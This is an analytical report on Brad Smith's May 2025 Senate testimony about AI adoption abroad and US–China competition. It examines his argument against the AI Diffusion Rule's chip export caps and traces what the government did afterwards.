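# Brad Smith's 2025 Senate Testimony on Foreign Adoption and the US–China AI Race

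## The hearing and the chip export rule in dispute

On 8 May 2025 Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, testified to a United States Senate committee about competition with China in artificial intelligence, which American politicians and executives usually call "the AI race". They disagree about what winning it would mean. Some judge it by the most capable models or the most computing power, and others by productivity at home. Smith gave most weight to the number of people and organisations in other countries who use American technology. His view mattered for policy because the government was then deciding how many advanced AI chips American companies could sell abroad, and to whom.

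Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, called the hearing and presided over most of it. The printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), lists 22 senators as present. It includes about three hours of testimony and questions, the witnesses' prepared statements, and their later written answers.

Smith brought a chart of what the industry calls the AI tech stack, the layers of technology that an AI service depends on. The bottom layer is infrastructure: land, electricity, cooling, data centres and the chips inside them, above all graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic for training and running models. The platform layer above it consists of the AI models, the data that feeds them and the software tools for building on them. The top layer is applications, the products people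 use. Smith argued that the layers drive one another, since the market grows as customers take up applications, and a larger market attracts investment in more infrastructure.

The four witnesses between them covered the whole stack:

- Lisa Su ran Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which designs chips for the infrastructure layer.
- Michael Intrator ran CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, also at the infrastructure layer. At the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres.
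- Sam Altman ran OpenAI, which makes models for the platform layer and an application, ChatGPT, that then had more than 500 million users a week.
- Smith's own company, Microsoft, works at all three layers. It builds data centres, offers models and sells an AI assistant called Copilot.

The witnesses' companies were also each other's customers and suppliers. CoreWeave had a contract worth nearly $12 billion to supply OpenAI with computing power, AMD worked with both OpenAI and Microsoft, and Microsoft built most of its Copilot products on OpenAI's models. Nobody on the panel came from a security agency or from the camp that favours tight chip controls. Each witness's company had products or services to sell, so their agreement that America should sell more AI abroad is weak evidence for the policy.

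### Why China dominated the session

Cruz opened by saying that America "has to beat China", and most of the senators who spoke after him assumed the same. Part of the reason was DeepSeek, a Chinese startup that had drawn worldwide attention early in 2025. Its chat app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in downloads, and it had released an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change.

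Late in the Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Cruz asked each witness how big a deal DeepSeek was. Altman thought it was not a huge deal. Su and Smith put it somewhere in between, and Intrator called it a starting gun for a public that had not yet noticed how capable China was. Smith said the firm had about 200 employees when it released the models, nearly all of them no more than four years out of university. He and Su made a similar point, that engineers who cannot get the best chips find other ways to make progress.

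Smith said that Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app because of concerns about data and propaganda, although its engineers had been able to alter the open model to remove what they considered harmful. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina separately feared that software developers, particularly in poorer countries, would build their products on freely available Chinese models. A better American model would not by itself resolve that concern about adoption abroad.

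The witnesses all thought the United States was ahead, but none claimed a comfortable lead. Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri estimated that China was two to six months behind on large language models and perhaps a couple of years behind on chips. When Cruz asked who was winning, Smith named adoption in the rest of the world as the "number-one factor".

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and now AI chips, came up mostly as a warning. Its equipment had spread through the phone networks of many countries before the US government began pressing for its removal. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the United States would face "another Huawei" if it moved slowly. Smith extended the comparison to AI hardware in his prepared statement, writing that China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips and was promising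 to build data centres for them.

Cruz argued that the United States would succeed through "innovation and adoption". He expected innovation to produce the breakthroughs and adoption to put the tools in the hands of American workers and businesses, making the country the leading user and exporter of AI. He saw regulation as the main threat to both. In the same speech he attacked European technology law, state AI bills and the Biden administration's rule on chip exports. He said the chip rule would have handed key markets to China.

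Cantwell disagreed with Cruz on many points, but she also wanted wider exports. The two had jointly urged the Biden administration not to adopt the chip rule. She called for "very broad distribution" of American chips. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic press release that day, *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, led with her push for faster adoption of American AI around the world.

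Her conditions were that buyers show that no chips were leaking to China and let American cloud companies into their markets. She wanted technical standards developed with other advanced democracies, but Cruz warned that "standards" is often a code word for regulation. She also objected to President Trump's use of trade policy, telling the committee that "export controls are not a trade strategy". Neither party's leader on the committee defended limits on how many chips friendly countries could buy.

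### The AI Diffusion Rule

Those limits came from a regulation formally titled "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) places it at the end of a long series of controls on advanced computing hardware. The new rule went much further, setting terms for chip sales to almost every country. It also controlled the trained parameters of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep them private.

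The rule was meant to promote exports of American AI as well as restrict them. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists as one aim that "the world's AI runs on American rails", a phrase that Cruz or Smith could have used. Another is to keep the technology from countries that use AI for mass surveillance or cyberattacks. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) adds that the rule should reduce the risks from an unchecked spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters of chips. The plan was to export widely, but into secure data centres and in limited amounts, and the limits on amounts caused most of the dispute.

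BIS sorted the world into three tiers. Tier One, made up of the United States and 18 close allies including Britain, Canada, Japan and Taiwan, faced few restrictions. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists Tier Three as Macau and countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, none of which could buy the chips. Every other country fell into Tier Two. Smith put their number at 120 and named Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) points out that this tier included both Singapore, which the United States trusts with F-35 fighter jets, and Yemen.

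BIS capped Tier Two countries by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, instead of by number of chips, so that a country could not get around its cap by buying fewer but faster chips. Each country received a default allocation of 790 million TPP. Perkins Coie equates this to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which works out to about 15,800 TPP each. A government that made certain commitments to the US government could double the allocation to 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 GPUs.

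The cap would have applied differently depending on the buyer and the size of the order, and small orders were exempt. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), any one recipient could take up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year under a licence exception. That is about 1,700 GPUs, and Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that such purchases did not count towards the national limit.

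Suppose a Polish company wanted 10,000 GPUs for a new data centre. It would need a licence, and its order would use up a fifth of Poland's default allocation. The company could instead apply to become a "national validated end user", a status for firms that met the rule's security conditions. BIS would then give it its own allocation, separate from Poland's. The White House put the ceiling for these firms at the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs over two years.

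Only companies headquartered in Tier One countries, such as Microsoft, were eligible for a "universal" version of the status. BIS confirmed that chips such a company shipped to its own data centre in Poland would not count against Poland's allocation either, although the rule limited how those companies could distribute their chips around the world.

These quantities were small compared with what the industry was building. CoreWeave alone was running about five times as many GPUs as the default allocation for an entire Tier Two country. In his prepared statement, Intrator also mentioned the European Union's plan for five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. One gigafactory in Poland would have used up even the doubled allocation, unless its operator had validated status.

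The rule also set security standards for companies seeking validated status. These companies would have to meet requirements on who owned them, who worked for them and where their equipment came from. They would also need AI-specific cybersecurity measures and compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security baseline for cloud services that handle its unclassified data. Smith supported these "qualitative standards" but objected to the caps.

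The rule had taken effect on 13 January, and companies could already use some of its exceptions by the time of the hearing. But exporters did not have to comply with its main obligations until 15 May, which was also the deadline for public comments, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). BIS had allowed a full year for a few provisions. At the hearing, a week before the May deadline, Cruz welcomed President Trump's confirmation that he planned to rescind the rule. Altman and Su spoke as if he had already done so, while Smith's prepared statement more accurately asked the administration to revise it. The Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule only after the hearing, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports.

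### Three meanings of "diffusion"

The rule's name adds to a confusion over the word "diffusion" throughout the record. When Smith wrote that the nation "must win the AI diffusion race", he meant the adoption of AI across the American economy. The policies he listed under that heading were worker training, AI education in schools and government use of AI.

Other speakers also used "diffusion" for adoption abroad. Intrator's statement has a section on the "global diffusion of the American AI stack", and Altman said that a new export policy should aim at "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion". Smith himself used the word loosely, at one point urging the country to drive diffusion "both domestically and as a leading American export". The AI Diffusion Rule, however, limited chip sales, so a senator could consistently support diffusion and oppose the rule.

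Cruz and Smith also meant different things by "adoption." Cruz's second factor was mainly adoption by Americans, with exports following from it. Smith's number-one factor was adoption outside the United States and China, where he said 78 percent of the world's people live. A country could do well on either measure and badly on the other, although the two men sounded as if they were making the same argument.

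### Microsoft's stake

Smith was open about Microsoft's financial interest in the question. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that the company was spending more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure that fiscal year, over half of it in the United States. It was building in more than forty countries, including regions where China had concentrated its investments, and had 872 permit applications under way when he last checked. It had also formed partnerships with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and two investors, the American asset manager BlackRock and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Together they aimed to raise up to $100 billion for AI infrastructure and supply chains.

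Such data centres are worth little without a steady supply of advanced chips, so any rule that made foreign customers doubt that supply would hurt Microsoft directly. The United Arab Emirates, where two of those partners are based, was in Tier Two.

Microsoft's interest in the caps themselves is harder to judge. According to SemiAnalysis, the companies that stood to gain validated status were mainly the American "hyperscalers", the few firms that run cloud data centres on the largest scale. Microsoft is one of them, and the rule could have left it with fewer local competitors in Tier Two countries. In a written answer to Cantwell after the hearing, Smith said that Microsoft disagreed with certain quantitative restrictions "absent a universal license". With that licence, Microsoft would have had much less to fear from the caps than a Polish or Indian company trying to build its own data centre.

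## Smith's case that adoption abroad decides the race

Cruz asked all four witnesses at the Senate Commerce Committee hearing who was winning the race. Altman began with models, Su with chips, and Intrator with the difficulty of building and powering data centres. Smith said the number-one factor was "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". He gave his reasons in a few sentences, and most of what he left out is in his prepared statement.

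Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, one that changes almost every sector of an economy. Smith's usual example is electricity, which he contrasts with single-purpose tools such as a lawn mower.
2. The countries that gain most from such a technology are the ones that use it most widely, and they need not be the ones that invented it. Smith's example is the United States, which overtook Britain in the 1800s by putting electricity and machine tools to broader use.
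3. Technology markets have network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or build on it.
4. The first supplier to establish itself in a country is therefore hard to displace. Smith expects a country that standardises on China's AI platform to go on relying on it.
5. Most of the world's potential customers live in neither the United States nor China.

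If all five steps hold, the country whose companies reach those customers first gets an advantage that better technology alone may not undo. That would explain why Smith ranked adoption above innovation. A rival can match a leading model within months, but an adopting country may keep its data centres, software and trained staff for many years.

The history in the second step supports adoption at home better than adoption abroad. Smith says the United States grew rich by using electricity in its own economy, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has developed a similar theory. By the same reasoning, if Kenyan companies widely used American AI, Kenya would get much of the productivity gain, and the United States would have to benefit in some other way.

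Smith also suggested other ways that adoption abroad could help the United States. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, a post from February 2025, he wrote that the company's ability to keep investing at its current level, including in America, depended partly on exports, and that its new data centres in Poland would use generators made in Indiana. At the hearing, Senator Todd Young of Indiana pointed to influence as a benefit, saying that American models would presumably carry American values on privacy, speech and religion. These benefits are plausible, but an aircraft exporter could claim most of them too, and they don't depend on AI being a general-purpose technology.

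### How exports moved from third place to first

Smith made the export argument four months before the hearing, in Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025). He published the essay on 3 January, ten days before BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, so the argument was not a response to the finished rule. But he already called for a "pragmatic export control policy" in the essay, and Microsoft already had a large foreign business to protect.

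The essay has three priorities: American technology and infrastructure, training in AI skills, and exports. Smith kept nearly the same order in his prepared statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, where the priorities became innovation, adoption at home and exports. He also reused much of the export passage. In both texts he wrote that the government was right to protect sensitive AI components, but that the race to spread American technology abroad was "even more important", and he expected the "fastest first mover" to win that race.

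Neither text ranks exports above innovation or adoption at home. Smith uses "even more important" to compare spreading the technology with protecting chips, and the prepared statement applies the first-mover claim to "this part of the race". Earlier in the hearing, when Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana asked for five words on what the industry needed from government, Smith chose "more electricians" and "broader AI education".

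The ranking therefore rests on Smith's reply to Cruz, who had asked specifically about beating China, and it makes most sense as a claim about that rivalry. Smith's written case for American prosperity gives at least as much weight to training American workers.

Smith's February post added that customers need confidence that they will be able to buy the computing capacity they need in future. A hospital group in Greece that expects to stay with its cloud provider for ten years, for example, will care about the provider's chip supply in year eight as well as year one, especially if switching is hard. A quantitative cap could therefore drive away customers even in countries far from reaching it. This is a better objection to the caps than a count of lost chip sales. But losing those customers helps China only if Chinese suppliers have chips to spare, and Smith himself called chips scarce.

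### What the population figures imply

Smith told Cruz that 18 percent of the world's people live in China, 4 percent in the United States and 78 percent somewhere else. He took the arithmetic no further, but a simple illustration shows how much the last group could matter. Suppose that each country's companies hold their entire home market and that the aim is to serve half of humanity:

- China starts with 18 percent and needs another 32. That is 41 percent of everyone else (32 ÷ 78).
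- The United States starts with 4 percent and needs another 46. That is 59 percent of everyone else (46 ÷ 78).

If the two countries reached equal shares of the population elsewhere, China would have 57 percent of the world's people and the United States 43 percent. By population, the United States has to do clearly better than China abroad just to draw level.

A headcount is a poor measure of the AI market, though. It gives a person who asks a chatbot one question a month the same weight as a bank that runs thousands of AI agents. It also includes the more than 700 million people who, by Smith's figure, have no electricity at home, about a ninth of the people in his 78 percent.

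The United States starts from a much stronger position when measured by spending or computing power. Smith guessed in a July 2025 interview with CSIS, a Washington think tank on whose board he sits, that 50 to 60 percent of big technology companies' spending on data centres was going to the United States, which has 4 percent of the world's people (*The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith*).

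Home markets are also less closed than the argument assumes. Americans downloaded DeepSeek's app in large numbers, and one person can use both countries' products. The 50 percent mark is not a special threshold either, since network effects may favour a supplier well before that point or hardly at all.

### Senator Kim's question about chips and applications

Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey cited Smith's 78 percent figure and asked the Senate Commerce Committee witnesses what the rest of the world was supposed to adopt. Adoption could mean other countries building on American infrastructure, or consumers using American applications. Altman called the two "heavily interrelated" and said he wanted the whole world to use the American stack, from chips to services like ChatGPT.

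Kim pressed Altman on whether a country's building on American infrastructure nearly guarantees, or at least makes it very likely, that its consumers will use American applications. Altman replied that it "probably does make it marginally more likely". He also warned of back doors and corrupted data in a stack that America does not trust.

The witness gave a modest answer despite having every reason to give a stronger one. The export rule dealt mainly with chips. If chip exports do little to bring in users for American applications, the case for them has to rest on chip and cloud revenue, security, or the harm of leaving the market to Huawei.

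Altman expected the layers of the stack to become more closely connected, saying it would increasingly be "a jointly designed system" and that separating them would not work well in practice. But a data centre full of American chips can run a Chinese model, and Microsoft had come close to separating the layers with DeepSeek by adapting the model and banning the app.

Su returned to Kim's question a few minutes later and described a different mechanism. She said that when American technology leads, more people adopt it and more developers work on it, which improves the technology and extends the lead. Altman made a similar argument about products to Senator Schmitt, though he admitted to "talking my book a little bit". He said companies learn from people who use a product every day for their hardest tasks, and he thought a rival with only good chips and models could not easily match that learning.

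Both mechanisms are plausible, and they support Smith's third step better than his own argument, which was only that network effects typically define technology markets. That claim is too general. A messaging app is useless to someone whose friends all use a different one, but a chatbot works well even if it has only one user. Altman made this distinction when he told Schmitt that people use AI "one on one", unlike social media. A larger user base benefits each AI user indirectly, through better software and more developers. A company can also gain those things at home, or buy some of them by hiring engineers and paying for data, so foreign users help but are not indispensable.

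### Testing the Huawei analogy

Smith told Cruz that the lesson of Huawei and 5G was that "whoever gets there first will be difficult to supplant". But in the history he gave in his prepared statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, the first movers lost to Huawei. He wrote that American and European companies, including Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia, first built the products that defined international standards. Huawei then invested in innovation, the Chinese government subsidised its sales, and Huawei's equipment became the backbone of many countries' networks.

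Smith gave much the same history to CSIS in July. He said the Chinese had used subsidies to effectively drive American and European suppliers out of Africa, especially in 4G and 5G.

The analogy could still hold, because each generation of mobile technology gives network operators a fresh choice of supplier, and Huawei may have arrived first in places with little existing equipment. The lesson would then be that the first company to offer a country something it can afford wins. But in that case price and credit matter at least as much as speed. An American company allowed to export unlimited chips could still lose to a Chinese one offering cheaper loans.

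Smith moved some way towards this view. In the January essay for Microsoft, he wrote that matching Chinese subsidies was not the government's main task, because China would struggle to match American private investment. He allowed that development banks and foreign aid might have a role in some places. At the hearing he said that the United States needed the "financial architecture" to reach countries across Africa, and by July he thought development finance from the US government and the World Bank would probably be necessary. He did not estimate on any of these occasions how much of Huawei's success came from subsidies and how much from good products.

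Smith was on firmer ground in saying that an established supplier is hard to remove. TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market* gives estimates from the research firm Dell'Oro for the first half of 2025, about five years after the first Trump administration took up the problem of Huawei's 5G equipment:

| Supplier | Share of worldwide revenue | Share outside China |
|---|---|---|
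| Huawei (China) | 31% | 21% |
| Nokia (Finland) | 13% | 17% |
| Ericsson (Sweden) | 12% | 16% |
| ZTE (China) | 10% | 4% |
| Cisco (United States) | 4% | 6% |

Huawei has kept its position since, with almost a third of the world market in 2025, according to TelecomTV's *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector*. IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Huawei gained share outside China, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points. Part of that shift came from faster growth in optical and routing equipment, which some suppliers sell more of than others, so it does not show that phone companies were returning to Huawei for 5G.

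The same data make "whoever gets there first" look too strong as a forecast for the whole world. After two decades of subsidised competition, Nokia and Ericsson together still took 33 percent of revenue outside China, against 25 percent for Huawei and ZTE. These averages could hide near-monopolies in particular African countries, and revenue understates how much equipment a cheaper supplier has installed.

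A European proposal gives some idea of what it costs to remove a supplier's equipment. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law to make its existing non-binding restrictions on risky suppliers mandatory. Mobile operators would have three years after the Commission designated a supplier as high-risk to remove its components from key parts of their 5G networks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026). The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts the cost to mobile operators at €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year over those three years. The total would be roughly €10 billion to €13 billion, or less than €30 for each person in the EU.

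A KPMG study for the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU gives a much larger figure, estimating that replacing Chinese suppliers would cost €367.8 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to The Next Web's *Chinese chamber of commerce puts a $432bn price tag*. Telecoms is only one of the 18 sectors included in that estimate, and the chamber has an obvious interest in a high number.

By the Commission's figures, a rich bloc can afford to replace Huawei in its mobile networks, but it has taken years just to reach a binding proposal. A poorer country that bought the equipment because it was cheap would find it much harder to pay for replacements. This kind of lock-in can be undone, but doing so is slow and expensive.

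### How far lock-in applies to AI

A phone network is mostly equipment that the operator owns and has to physically replace to switch suppliers. Only part of the AI stack is like that, so the cost of switching depends on the layer.

Chips come with software that ties developers to them. Nvidia, the dominant American chipmaker, has a programming system called CUDA. Programmers have spent years writing AI code for it, and moving that code to another company's chips takes work. Su's feedback loop is probably strongest here. For now it favours the United States, because a foreign developer who moves to Huawei's chips must also give up CUDA.

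Large buyers can pay to escape dependence on one chip supplier, however. Microsoft and OpenAI both work with AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival. In a written answer to the Senate Commerce Committee, Intrator said that CoreWeave relied on open hardware standards to deploy the mix of equipment its customers wanted. Such standards make it easier to change suppliers, and a data centre owner can reconsider its choice each time it buys new chips.

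Cloud services most closely resemble the telecom case. A provider must find land, secure electricity and obtain permits before it can serve a country from inside its borders, and a competitor must do the same. Smith noted in his February post for Microsoft that local data centres let nearby customers use AI services with little delay. Customers then store their data with the provider, connect their other software to its services and train their staff to use them. The first-mover argument is most convincing for this layer, which is also where Microsoft has the most to gain from it.

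Models are much easier to replace. A cloud customer can switch models without changing providers, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model. Smith's description of the platform layer lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Microsoft.

Replacing a model still takes work, as Smith's account of Copilot's safety checks shows. OpenAI tests its model, a joint OpenAI–Microsoft board decides whether it is safe to deploy, and Microsoft then runs its own tests and simulated attacks on the finished product. A company that changed the model in such a product would have to repeat much of that work. But engineers and reviewers can do this without replacing any buildings, and it gives a country little reason to stay with an inferior model for a decade.

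People keep using an application out of habit and because it stores information about them. In a six-week trial at the Texas Department of Transportation, 68 percent of participants made an AI assistant part of their daily work, according to Smith's prepared statement. Altman told Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas that AI systems are most useful when they become very personalised, and that they will learn about people over the course of their lives. He raised this as a privacy problem, but it would also discourage switching, because a new assistant would have none of a user's history unless the old company let them transfer it.

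Habits also take a long time to form. Smith told CSIS that no technology had ever reached everyday use by 80 percent of Americans in under a decade, and he expected AI to take up to 20 years. If other countries adopt AI at a similar pace, most of the people in his 78 percent have not yet settled on an AI application, and a company that arrives second could still win them.

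## What Smith asked for and what the government did

American export policy can still affect which AI supplier foreign customers choose if most of them have not yet chosen one. Smith's most detailed request was about chip exports. Late in the Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Cruz asked each witness what, if anything, should replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Smith replied that the witnesses had collectively already discussed "the right recipe".

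Smith wanted the government to drop the quantitative caps on Tier Two countries and keep the security standards. American companies could then send even their most advanced GPUs to a foreign data centre, provided that a "trusted provider" ran it. The operator would have to meet physical and cybersecurity standards, prevent anyone from diverting the chips, deny access to the Chinese military wherever the data centre was, and block uses such as designing a biological or nuclear weapon. Smith did not say who would count as a trusted provider, although his plan would rely on that decision for much of the control over exports that the caps had provided.

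In his written answer to Cantwell, Smith also objected to the "tiering" of countries, but he opposed only "certain" quantity limits "absent a universal license", an exception he had not mentioned at the hearing. Cantwell had also asked where the United States should focus so that adversaries did not get there first. Smith did not name a country or region in his reply, which is surprising because he thought the first mover would win.

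### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025, five days after the hearing, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The decision can't be credited to Smith's testimony, because President Trump had decided to rescind the rule before Smith spoke, and the committee's leaders in both parties already opposed it. Companies such as Nvidia had also fought the rule since its announcement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

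The decision gave Smith only half of what he wanted, because in setting the whole rule aside, the department lifted the caps but also stopped applying the rule's new security conditions. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that the department issued the same day, on the use of American chips to train AI models, the diversion of chips, and China's own advanced chips. On Chinese chips, the department's position was that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls, as Nextgov/FCW reported. That could help American suppliers abroad by making it legally risky to buy from their main Chinese competitor.

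The rule itself remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The department had published two versions of its announcement, saying in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other, more accurately, that it had "initiated" one. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the department had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the blanket refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

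The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the unenforced rule, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. Meanwhile, the department drafted a regulation that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. It withdrew the draft in March 2026 without giving details, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

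Smith's best argument against the caps was that they made customers doubt their future supply. The government removed the caps in practice when it stopped enforcing them, but a foreign customer planning ten years of purchases still had reason to worry, because the old rule could in principle be enforced again and the government was for a time considering a broader one.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls on China, argued that non-enforcement had also harmed security by partly suspending controls on selling high-end chips to Chinese firms (FDD, 2026). On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance stating that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China required a licence. The firms could keep running chips they had already bought. FDD inferred that American companies had been making such sales illicitly,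 but guidance that clarifies a requirement does not prove that anyone broke it.

### What replaced it

BIS issued a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so the agency may still revise it. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the investor newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two changes that bear directly on Smith's requests:

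- **Remote access.** Exporters need a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- **Country licences.** BIS restored the older licence requirements for several groups of countries. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips sent there would be diverted.

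Smith wanted to keep the Chinese military out of foreign data centres. The new remote-access control goes further and covers Chinese companies in general. It would apply to a Malaysian data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to a Chinese online retailer, even if the retailer had no military customers.

The country licences give Smith part of what he asked for. The national allocations are gone, and Poland, Switzerland, Greece and India are not among the five added countries. But the government still sorts countries by risk. Of the nine Tier Two countries that Smith named in his prepared statement, Singapore and Indonesia now need licences under the new provision, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in one of the older groups. A licence requirement can also be harder on a buyer than a cap, because under a cap the buyer at least knows how much it may have.

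In the five added countries, the licence requirement does not apply to shipments for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, although the exporter must report those shipments. Microsoft could therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence if it qualified, while a Malaysian competitor would need one for the same chips. This exemption is close to the "universal license" in Smith's answer to Cantwell. It helps American cloud companies more than it helps foreign customers who want to own their infrastructure, and those customers are the most likely to consider a Chinese supplier.

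The new rule had separate causes. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Morrison Foerster describes it in the context of worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. None of these accounts suggests that BIS was carrying out a plan from the 2025 hearing.

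### The programme to export American AI packages

Smith also wanted active support for exports, including financing to reach African markets. His prepared statement called for a national policy that balanced export controls with "trade support".

Trump's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, signed on 23 July 2025, set up a federal programme along these lines. Groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips and cloud services to models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government can then support the packages it selects, for example with loans, loan guarantees and technical assistance. Exporters must still comply with export controls on chips.

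The order closely follows Smith's argument, since it treats the whole stack as an export and uses public finance to compete for customers. But the idea already had wide support among the other witnesses and senators.

In October 2025, three months after the order, the Commerce Department was still asking companies how the programme's packages and selection process should work. Signed contracts would be a better measure of results than proposals, but a sale that Microsoft would have made anyway should not count as a success for the policy. The company was already building data centres abroad before the programme existed.

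### Permits, workers, research and data

Smith's main complaint about building in the United States was the federal wetlands permit, which the Army Corps of Engineers administers. He told Senator Budd that Microsoft usually got its state and local permits in six to nine months, while the wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months. His prepared statement also asked for firm timelines and a single lead agency for each project.

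In July 2025, an executive order directed the Army to consider whether data centre projects needed a nationwide permit. Such a permit gives standing approval to projects that do little damage to protected waters, so they avoid a full individual review. In January 2026, the Army Corps of Engineers listed data centres among the commercial developments that can use one of its existing nationwide permits. That permit covers only projects that destroy no more than half an acre of protected waters, so a large campus on wet ground may still need the full review. Smith acknowledged at the hearing that both the Biden and Trump administrations were already working on the problem.

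**Electricians.** Smith estimated that the country would need to recruit and train half a million new electricians over ten years. He wanted existing training funds and tax incentives to support apprenticeships, and he wanted high schools to offer more shop classes. Two weeks before the hearing, Trump had signed an order on skilled trades that called for a plan to pass one million new active apprentices. Smith praised the order in his prepared statement, so it was not a response to his testimony. The target covers all occupations, so meeting it would not show whether the country will get enough electricians.

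Smith called AI training the most important ingredient of adoption in the United States. He praised another April order, on AI education for young people, and suggested that Congress let school districts use existing federal money for AI learning. In July 2025 the Department of Education confirmed that schools could spend certain federal grants this way.

Policy on digital skills for adults moved in the other direction. On the day of the hearing, Trump announced that he was ending Digital Equity Act grants, which paid for such training. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked Smith in writing how abandoning such programmes might hurt the US's ability to compete with China. Smith agreed that government should invest in skills and described a Microsoft programme for community colleges, but did not defend the Act.

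**Basic research.** Smith asked for more money for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities. Six days before he testified, the White House had proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half. In a written answer to Senator Young, Smith warned that cuts to basic research could delay or derail American progress in AI. Universities and scientific societies also campaigned against the cut, and several senators criticized it at the hearing. Congress largely rejected the cut and gave the NSF about $8.75 billion for 2026, roughly 3 percent less than the year before.

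**Public data.** Smith described the federal government as one of the largest untapped sources of training data. In written answers he proposed a national campaign for bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Smithsonian to digitise and share their collections. He also wanted a fund to open up paywalled research papers. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build a platform for training AI models on federal scientific data, as part of a programme called the Genesis Mission. The platform serves research more than the open commercial use Smith had in mind.

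**Immigration.** Of all Smith's requests, the government most clearly went against the one on immigration. Smith told Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska that America's greatest advantage in digital technology had been attracting the world's best people and giving them access to venture capital. He later asked for faster visas and green cards for highly skilled workers. In September 2025 Trump instead imposed a $100,000 payment on many new applications for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for such workers.

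### From licensing to a warning against pre-approval

Cruz asked the witnesses how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI like the one he attributed to Europe. Smith agreed with Altman, who had called the idea disastrous, and said the country must be "very careful" to avoid pre-approval requirements, including at the state level. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii replied that he did not think anyone, even on the Democratic side, was proposing a European-style system.

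Less than two years earlier, Smith had supported a framework proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, under which an independent body would license certain AI developers. Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, called it "a strong and positive step". He told their Senate subcommittee that the risks of the most capable models were too important to leave to self-regulation alone.

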